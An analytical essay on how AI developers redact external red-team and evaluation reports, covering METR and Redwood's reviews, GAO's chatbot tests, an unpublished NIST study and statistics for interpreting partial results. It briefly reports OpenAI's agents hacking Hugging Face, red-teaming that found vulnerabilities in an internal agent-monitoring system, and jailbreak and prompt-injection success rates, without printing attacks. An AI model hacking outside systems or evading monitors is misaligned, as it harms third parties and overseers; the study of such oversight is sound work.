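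But an evaluator who comments on redactions may miss evidence that the developer never put in the report. In an updated version of its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the section on automated research. That section still relied heavily on private evidence. Anthropic summarised the results of its internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey on internal use of its models, without publishing the underlying material. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

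For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved what private information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the main public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit certain reports for approval.

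Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could also withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers know that four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth started and left. The companies could have METR anonymise information instead of cutting it, which preserves more evidence but makes the companies harder to hold to account. If a report reveals that one of four companies has a serious weakness, a customer or legislator doesn't know which one to question.

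In its redaction statement for that report, METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, a decision it calls "a subjective judgment call". The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not flag them. So a statement that flagged no redactions meant that METR thought the cuts did not matter much, even if there were a fair number of them.

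METR used nearly the same wording in August 2026, after investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the investigators explicitly noted. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data turned out to have gaps.

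OpenAI also influenced this report before it was written. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI defined 7 to 13 July as the period in scope. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. If something relevant had happened on 20 July, the investigators might never have learned of it, and they could have written an honest redaction statement that left it out. Readers therefore need to know the scope and access to interpret such a statement, and the investigators disclosed both.

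### The exercise inside OpenAI

OpenAI had much more control over the publication of another METR and Redwood project that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misaligned behaviour. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe "a deep level of access". The testers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitor's instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities.

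OpenAI's researchers and security staff then received the findings in a 61-page internal report. The leadership teams of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). On 22 October, the public received a short post about the findings.

At a good evaluator, colleagues normally read a draft, ask how its author reached a conclusion and catch mistakes, so that the findings don't rely on one person's judgement. Here the testers' own leaders had the 38-page version, which was 23 pages shorter than the original. (OpenAI didn't necessarily remove exactly 23 pages of findings, since page counts also depend on layout.) The leaders could question the two testers about the missing evidence only if the testers were free to discuss it. The redactions may therefore have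 weakened the evaluators' internal checks as well as the public account.

METR accepted a similar restriction at Anthropic. One of its employees spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reported in March that the full 26-page report went to Anthropic and a redacted version to a subset of METR's staff. METR first discussed some of the findings publicly two months later, in the *Frontier Risk Report*. So an evaluator may be able to publish more about an exercise after a brief first account, if the developer agrees.

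The post about OpenAI was short for two reasons. METR and Redwood had agreed from the start to publish only a brief, high-level account, and OpenAI could then redact anything it determined "in its sole discretion" to be confidential or sensitive. If a finding is missing from the post, an outsider can't tell whether the evaluators left it out for brevity or OpenAI removed it. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR described the exercise as a pilot of deep access, not an attempt to provide full public transparency about the monitoring.

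The agreement allows redactions for confidentiality and sensitivity, but gives OpenAI "sole discretion" to decide whether those grounds apply. "Sensitive" could describe a vulnerability that would help an attacker, and also a finding that would embarrass the company. The evaluators could argue that OpenAI had gone too far, but the contract gave them no power to overrule it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used its discretion to hide embarrassing findings, though under these terms outsiders would probably not see such evidence even if it had.

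Although METR had no independent right to describe the cuts, at least one was visible. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI redacted the details of one vulnerability that the post mentions, so readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns. But they can't assume that the evaluators could disclose every cut this way, since they needed OpenAI's consent. Readers therefore learn very little when the post doesn't mention a redaction on some subject.

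The evaluators said they endorse each finding they present. This means OpenAI didn't rewrite any finding until they no longer believed it, but the selection of findings could still be misleading. Suppose evaluators find ten weaknesses, six of them severe, and the developer cuts five of the severe ones. The evaluators could sincerely endorse the five that remain, and readers would still think the system much safer than it is.

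OpenAI's claim to have patched the vulnerabilities covers only those that affected its production safeguards, and the evaluators have not verified it. They would need new access to test the repairs and a new agreement to publish the results.

The post came out ten weeks after the exercise ended and described the monitoring system as it existed on and before 21 July. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, so readers in October were learning about a system that had since changed. Delay is useful because it gives a company time to fix a weakness before anyone reads about it, but it also lets the company answer almost any unflattering finding by saying that the system has changed. According to CNA, METR proposed in October that developers commit to timely publication. METR and Redwood also said that they expected more transparency in future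 evaluations.

### An assessment with most of the evidence cut

METR's second risk assessment exercise ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results one week later. METR had assessed four companies in the first exercise, but this time it studied only Anthropic, to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

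METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The report has a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and it covers every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions either in that table or elsewhere in the text.

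Anthropic did not redact METR's central estimate, which Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as roughly a doubling of the rate at which capabilities had advanced from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. An economist who suspects that METR overlooked a shortage of computing power therefore can't check how METR considered it.

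METR says that much of the missing evidence also had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to put it together. In its redaction summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, given how much is at stake.

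In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this makes it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended the cuts, arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

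The two autumn publications show why the right to describe redactions matters. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from its assessment, but readers know this and can lower their confidence accordingly. OpenAI may have removed far more or far less of importance from the post on its monitoring, and readers have no way to find out. An outsider could learn more from a heavily redacted report that describes its redactions frankly than from a less redacted one that doesn't describe them.

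### Whether such reports are independent

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident announced that METR and Redwood would publish an "independent" report. Some readers of that investigation rejected the word, pointing out that OpenAI could redact the text and refuse to invite the investigators back if it disliked what they wrote. They thought the company got the good publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. One critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

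The threat to future access doesn't have to be explicit. METR can test a public model without permission, but it needs the developer's consent to examine an internal one or interview staff. A reader commented under METR's *Frontier Risk Report* that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR acknowledged in the report that its need for good working relationships affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered companies the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each of these decisions might be sensible by itself, but they all favour the developer.

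Developers also choose their evaluators, which experts raised as a concern in the Reuters report carried by CNA. A developer can hire an evaluator known for gentle reviews over one known for harsh ones and give it excellent publication terms, so no redaction clause would fix this problem.

Money is probably a smaller problem for METR. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies do give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR estimated that the Hugging Face investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of tokens, at OpenAI's expense. But METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably survive without free tokens. It would have more trouble replacing the access, which leaves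 it dependent on the companies, while Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both financial and operational independence among the things evaluators need.

These objections are good reasons not to treat such reports like crash investigations, but they don't show that the reports are worthless. A redaction statement is informative if the evaluator would have written something different had the cuts been worse.

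The value of a clean statement, one saying that the developer cut nothing important, depends on how often the evaluator would disclose important cuts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers make important cuts to half of all reports, and that an evaluator always issues a clean statement when the cuts are unimportant. If the evaluator would disclose important cuts four times in five, a clean statement lowers the probability of important cuts from 50% to about 17%. If it would disclose them only one time in five, the probability falls only to about 44%. Critics and defenders of the reports disagree about how candid an evaluator can be when it wants the developer to invite it back.

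METR's record gives the defenders some support. METR issued a clean statement about the Hugging Face report in August and a damning one about Anthropic's redactions in November, so it doesn't offer the same reassurance every time. It also published its opinion that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic kept working with METR. But this record covers only engagements that ended in a publication. It would omit any case in which a company vetoed a review or silently left a pilot, and those are the cases in which candour would have had the worst consequences.

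OpenAI could remove any vulnerability it considered sensitive from the October post, and several remained. Readers can be fairly confident that these were real, because a company has little reason to let outsiders publish false weaknesses in its own systems, and the outsiders say they believe what they wrote. Readers should be much less confident about any reassuring results in the post, since a developer has no motive to cut those.

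Even a candid evaluator can be wrong about which evidence matters. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR and took part in the Hugging Face investigation, though the essay gives her personal views. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. Two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same private evidence. If the developer gives only one of them access and redacts the evidence, readers won't learn what the other would have concluded.

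## Reasons to withhold and reasons to release in full

Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's autumn assessment by arguing that the missing details would help other developers go faster. Labs have several other reasons to withhold red-team findings, and some are very good. But a finding has several parts, including the attack, how often it worked, which safeguard failed and whether the fix held. A reason to withhold one part often doesn't justify withholding the others.

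### What labs have reason to withhold

Withholding dangerous knowledge about biology and chemistry is the easiest to defend. If testers get a model to give real help with a weapon, the transcript contains that help and will still be dangerous after the developer fixes the model. The prompts are risky too, since they may work on other companies' models. An editor may also reasonably cut details that look harmless separately but together would help an attacker.

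This argument doesn't apply to most of the numbers. The 82.9% refusal rate OpenAI published from SecureBio's tests of Astra contains no biological information. An attacker might use a low rate to choose a model, but could learn the same thing by trying a few. So the editor could cut the prompts, the answers and the details of the attack scenario, and keep the number of testers, their hours, the success rate and an expert's opinion of how much the answers would help.

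Publishing the details of a security flaw is dangerous only until the developer fixes it. Before then, anyone who reads about a working attack can use it, and a skilled attacker may need only a hint about where to look. This could justify withholding even the type of flaw for a few weeks, but the redaction should have an end date. In the meantime, the developer can disclose that testers found a serious flaw and when it expects to publish the details.

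Trade secrets cover much more. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to keep private, including a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture, its training methods and data, and its safeguards. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned one of these algorithms from a red-team report could save a lot of money. According to Reuters, AI companies also worry that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to competitors.

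Few red-team results depend on such secrets. A developer can disclose that an attack got past a filter 9 times in 50 without explaining how it built the filter. Some details are harder to separate, such as the exact version of the model the testers attacked. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a precise description of the version could reveal something about the model's design. They also point out that a vague one could let a developer have one model tested and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let readers match a test to a product without learning anything else about either.

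Privacy matters when testers read real users' conversations or interview staff. METR and Redwood spoke to about a dozen people at OpenAI, and in a group that small a job title might identify someone. Engineers will probably also be less frank if they expect their words to be published. An editor can remove names, paraphrase quotations and replace a user's conversation with an invented one that shows the same failure. The editor should usually keep what an engineer revealed about the company's decisions, because the company has no personal privacy.

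Test questions lose their value once they are public, because a later model may be trained on them and its score will then partly measure memory. The testers can still publish the number of questions, the scoring rules, the human scores and a few examples they no longer plan to use. Published jailbreaks also lose value as tests, because every developer can train its models to resist them. But that training would make models safer against those particular attacks, so the lost test value is a weaker reason to withhold jailbreaks than to withhold test questions.

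Some tests also expose the developer to prosecution. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law forbids everyone except law enforcement from generating child sexual abuse imagery, even to find out whether a model can produce it. Developers therefore report that they test related but legal concepts, or avoid such testing entirely. A full account of tests close to the legal line could become evidence against the company that ran them. But a developer could withhold those details and still disclose whether it tested the model directly, indirectly or not at all.

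Embarrassment alone doesn't justify any redaction. A lab that publishes a 12% failure rate may look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, which is unfair if the competitor's model fails twice as often. This is a good reason to make both labs publish, and for the first lab to explain how hard its testers tried, which would help readers interpret the 12%.

### What full release would achieve

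Outsiders with a full report could find errors its authors missed. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* notes that Anthropic admitted its testing setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially on tasks with external tools. Readers with the code and transcripts could estimate the size of any disadvantage.

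Labs could also learn from one another's failures. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked whether there were mechanisms to promote the uptake of lessons from red-team exercises. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was one such mechanism. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied fairly readily with requests for help with weapons and drugs, and OpenAI found that Claude was more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than its own models. If labs don't share attacks, each has to discover them separately, perhaps when a criminal uses them. But labs can share attacks privately, so this argument supports sharing within the industry more than publication.

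Buyers and governments have more to gain from publication, because they need to compare products. After a public contest that it ran with UK AISI, Gray Swan published attack success rates (successful attacks divided by conversations) for named models. The most robust was a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1.47%, and the least robust was a Llama 3.3 model at 6.49%. These models are old now, but a buyer at the time could have used the ranking. Gray Swan also reported on the same page that testers broke every model many times for every type of behavior, which makes the low percentages less reassuring.

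Full release would also make selective reporting harder. If a lab has to publish an entire report, it can't keep the successful defenses and cut the failures. But it could still commission ten exercises and release only the three most flattering reports. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every exercise, and outsiders would need to know how many there were.

Apart from helping attackers, the most serious drawback of full release is that it could make the internal reports worse. Testers who know that everything they write will be public may leave out their suspicions and half-finished ideas, which may be what the developer's engineers most need to read. This is a reason to let testers write a second document for the public, but not to let the developer decide what goes in that document.

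### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies and security researchers have dealt with a similar conflict for decades. If a researcher publishes a flaw immediately, criminals can use it before the maker has a fix, but if she tells only the maker, the maker may do nothing. In coordinated disclosure, she reports the flaw privately and gives the maker a deadline to write and distribute a patch. She publishes the details when the deadline passes, even if the patch isn't ready, though she may allow a short extension. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

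The deadline works because the researcher can publish without the maker's permission. She usually found the flaw in a product that anyone can buy. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement cannot publish without permission, so the deadline would have to be in the contract before the work began.

For products already on sale, Shayne Longpre and other researchers have proposed a system closer to the one used for software flaws. MIT News, summarizing an article in WIRED, lists three measures: standard reports for AI flaws, infrastructure at the big AI firms for outsiders to disclose flaws, and a system for sharing flaws between providers. Sharing matters more for AI than for most software because an attack on one company's chatbot may also work on another's. Publishing the attack after the first company has fixed its chatbot would then expose the second.

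Whether a deadline makes sense depends on what the testers found. Some findings are ordinary software bugs in the systems around the model, such as a wrongly set permission or a log that misses certain events. Engineers can fix these in days or weeks and rerun the attack to check the fix, so 90 days should usually be enough.

A jailbreak is harder to fix completely. A developer can quickly block one phrasing, but a slightly different one may still work, and a retrained model may refuse only most of the time. After 90 days the repair might be partial, like the one in the invented example that reduced an attack's successes from 31 in 50 to 9 in 50. The developer could then publish both success rates and the general kind of attack, and withhold the exact phrasing for longer.

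Other jailbreaks expose a weakness in the whole design. CyberScoop reported that government testers found a universal jailbreak of Claude so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching it. A rebuild like that could reasonably take longer than a standard deadline allows. The evaluator could grant an extension if the developer discloses and explains the delay.

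No disclosure deadline would give developers enough time to eliminate prompt injection or jailbreaks in general. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt-injection attacks were succeeding less often as training methods improved. But *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), by Congress's investigative agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. If developers could withhold findings about these attacks until they solved the problem, they could withhold them indefinitely. Attackers already know these attacks exist, so publishing a general description and a success rate would help them little.

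The analogy is also weak for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can release a safer version but can't repair the copies people already have. But the owner of a copy can often remove its safeguards by training it further, so publishing a jailbreak may add little to what a determined attacker could do anyway. The analogy fails for instructions for making a weapon, because patching the model doesn't make the instructions any less useful.

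### Between full release and silence

Delayed release suits findings about flaws that the developer can fix, and the main problem is deciding who sets the date. If the developer can keep postponing it, the evaluator has only the developer's promise to publish. If the date were fixed and the report included a short note on what had changed since the test, readers could judge whether the results were out of date.

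A lab could instead give the full text to a government body and a summary to the public. Some attack data is already handled this way. NIST, the US standards agency, says its testing centre, CAISI, will receive the attack strategies that participants submitted to a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan. CAISI can use them to improve its own tests without anyone having to publish them.

But the public benefits only if the government body publishes something. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. That month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, Budd's office, 2026). In November,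 the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the centre, by then renamed, as having stopped publishing its research. The article compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

The rules for the government's own reviews of new models are secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results, or even disclose whether a company had taken part. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that the public therefore can't judge the quality or relevance of the tests. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics also warned the secrecy might give some companies a head start. Security agencies may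 have good reasons to withhold parts of an assessment, but those reasons don't justify hiding whether it took place. Giving a regulator the full text would work much better if the regulator had to publish a summary.

Vetted researchers could read the full report under confidentiality terms. They could check the statistics, look for weak reasoning and disagree with the evaluator without the attacks being made public. Kale and colleagues want vetted institutions to have a legal way to test models for child abuse imagery, which ordinary researchers can't do at all. If a developer chose who could read its report, though, it could leave out its critics. The chosen researchers would also need the right to publish their conclusions, or the public wouldn't learn what they had found.

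The fourth possibility is to publish the results without the attack material, as GAO did in November 2026. In covert tests that spring, its investigators took less than 12 hours on each of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to get around the safeguards and obtain information that could help someone carry out an attack. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that GAO withheld the prompts and the specific "recipes" for safety reasons. GAO also did not disclose which model had produced which result.

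GAO still disclosed the time limit, described how the safeguards had responded, and explained that it had checked the plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts. It also published some of the models' mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that these included inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. Leaving out the mistakes would have made GAO's report more alarming and less accurate.

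GAO printed the companies' replies with its report, and they show the drawbacks of the cuts. OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT supplied from what investigators added from other sources. Readers can't check this without the transcripts. OpenAI also said that it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer Astra model, and that Astra generally refused more often, but GAO did not verify this. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO should probably grant this request privately, since a developer can't easily defend against an attack it hasn't seen.

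Hiding the models' names is harder to justify as a safety measure than hiding the prompts, but publishing the names would not have allowed a fair comparison here. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid, so the scores were not directly comparable. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons between platforms. The case for anonymity would be much weaker in a larger exercise that gave every model the same tasks.

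### What evaluators need to keep from developers

Evaluators also need to keep some information secret, often from the developer. A developer that knows the test questions can train its next model on them, and one that knows only how the score is calculated can still raise it without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars detected official test conditions and ran more cleanly during the test. AI developers wouldn't need to detect a test, since they usually know about every one and control the system throughout.

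They define the conflict with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Training data is a typical case, because the owner wants to protect it and the evaluator may need it to find out whether the model had already seen the answers. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>M</sub> the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. If these overlap as well, the problem is mutual. The owner may not need the test questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The obvious way to get this is to read the evaluator's queries, which contain the questions.

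Most outside evaluators reach a model through the developer's servers, so the developer could record everything they type. Some developers promise not to keep the queries, but evaluators may be unable to verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

A developer might reply that it can help the evaluator do better work if it knows the plan. Anthropic made this point after an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, saying that it could have helped the testers find more concerning behavior if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but argue that the evaluator could get much of the benefit from deeper access and more information about the model, without revealing its methods.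 The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but that seems a fairly small drawback if the developer can't prepare for the test.

The need for secrecy also conflicts with the case for full release, because the public can't check a method that the evaluator won't describe. One proposed remedy is an accreditation body that would inspect evaluators' methods and approve the good ones. Another is to keep only the most sensitive evaluations private and be more open about the rest. Evaluators could also publish a test once they stop using it, though this would be unwise if the questions contained dangerous information.

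Technical solutions are at an early stage. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust it. Cryptography might one day let a developer prove that it isn't recording an evaluator's queries, although Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that had achieved this. Secure hardware has worked in a demonstration, but the demonstration only ran a benchmark, and it let the evaluator see the model's architecture.

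### The unpublished study of October 2024

Around 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an investigation by WIRED. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organizes AI evaluations. The targets included an AI security product, a system for generating video avatars and Meta's Llama model. The researchers also used NIST's AI risk framework and found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

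NIST didn't publish the completed report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that it was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, so the change of president may not be the whole explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The evidence for a political motive therefore comes from unofficial accounts, some of them anonymous, but the reported reasons did not include any danger from publication.

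Safety concerns would have justified only some of the cuts. NIST could have removed the 139 methods or delayed publication until the companies had fixed what they could. The companies had submitted their own systems and had representatives present, so NIST could easily have given them a private report with a deadline. The criticism of NIST's framework would not have helped an attacker, and the government could have used it. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for the same kind of red-teaming and for revisions to the same framework.

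NIST does not appear to have released the report since. In a September 2025 blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed that it "was never published". A month later, the organizers described the exercise in a short paper, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). They recruited the testers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round and divided them into two teams, which attacked systems from four owners. The paper lists none of the 139 methods and refers to the organizers' partner as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". NIST (2025) published a report on the wider pilot programme in November 2025, but it is separate from the testers' report on the conference. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from people who spoke to a reporter.

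## What a reader can infer from a partial report

The public knows that testers in the Arlington exercise found 139 ways around the safeguards, but not how many attempts they made. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the safeguards were very weak or the testers very persistent. System cards often report that testers found nothing, but not how hard the testers tried.

### Clean results

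Suppose a safeguard fails against 1% of attacks and testers try 300 attacks. The chance that they see no failures is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. Seeing no failures in 300 attempts is therefore just enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, after *n* independent attempts with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. That is 6% for 50 attempts and 0.1% for 3,000.

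Doctors call this the rule of three, and use it when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Readers of a red-team report need similar information. The rule gives an upper bound, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can overstate the frequency of unobserved side effects. Likewise, a test in which a safeguard blocks all 50 attempts is no reason to believe that it fails 6% of the time.

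The number of attempts also matters when testers do find failures. OpenAI published SecureBio's 82.9% refusal rate for Astra without the number of requests. That rate could come from 34 refusals in 41 requests or from 340 in 410. The 95% interval would be roughly 69% to 91% in the smaller test and 79% to 86% in the larger one.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks (*p* = 1%), this chance is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

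Gray Swan's prompt injections had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once within 15 attempts per scenario. If all the scenarios were equally vulnerable, each attempt would have about a 0.6% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success within 100 attempts would be about 45%. But if the injections succeed quickly in a few scenarios and never succeed in the rest, the figure for 100 attempts would still be 8.5%. Readers would need the results for each scenario to know which is closer to the truth.

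These calculations assume that attempts are independent, meaning the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Skilled attackers learn from each refusal, so their hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first. In that case, the formula understates the danger.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks when the attempts depend on one another. If 300 attempts are all variations on one idea that was never going to work, testers learn very little from the last 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last, has run only one trial. To run a second, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

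By that count, the four firms that failed to find a qualifying jailbreak of Astra may have run as few as four trials. For so few trials 3/*n* is a bad approximation, and the exact upper bound is about 53%. So their result is compatible with a fifth, similar firm having a better than even chance of breaking the safeguards. The bound would be much lower if the firms ran many separate campaigns, but OpenAI doesn't say how many they ran.

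Fixed lists of prompts have a milder version of this problem, because several prompts often share a template. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is how strongly their results correlate. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 prompts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only a rough approximation for rare failures.

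Readers also need to know what the lab counted. In a 2023 example that Kaur discusses, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, 4 to 20 responses could have been bad. The rate per response, which is what users care about, could therefore be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

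### Choosing which test to publish

A lab can mislead readers with accurate numbers if it chooses which test to publish. Suppose a safeguard fails 10% of the time, and the lab tests it with 20 independent sets of prompts, making 50 attempts with each set. A typical set produces about 5 failures. Each set has a 3.4% chance of producing at most one failure, so the chance that at least one of the 20 sets does so is about 50%.

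If the lab publishes only that set, readers see a failure rate of 2% or lower. Even a careful reader who calculates the 95% upper bound for 1 failure in 50 gets about 9%, which is still below the true rate.

If the lab published all 20 sets, readers would see around 100 failures in 1,000 attempts. If it published only the best set but disclosed that there were 19 others, readers would at least know to discount the result.

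This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer may sincerely think that the set with the fewest failures was the one the team had configured properly. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) refers to a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that misrepresent what AI systems can do without being outright misconduct.

### When silence is bad news

Readers who know that a lab has left something out have to decide what to assume about the missing information. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do.

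*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the number, even though he has no competitors.

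*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reported a similar result the same year. In its model, any information a salesman withholds is unfavorable to his product.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains how withholding information can break down in steps, which economists call unravelling. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their average. The average of the students who are still silent then falls to 2.45, which gives more of them a reason to reveal theirs, and so on until only the worst student is left with nothing to gain by it.

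If labs behaved like Grossman's seller, readers could assume the worst result consistent with what a lab disclosed. If a card gave an attack's success rate as "below 10%", they could infer a rate just below 10%, since a lab with a rate of 1% would have printed that. If a card gave no success rate, they could infer that the attack always worked.

But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that buyers can verify what the seller tells them, and that they know he has the information. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Robust safeguards" is more like the doctor's claim, while a success rate is more like the diamond's weight, except that outsiders usually can't measure it themselves.

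### When readers don't know whether a result exists

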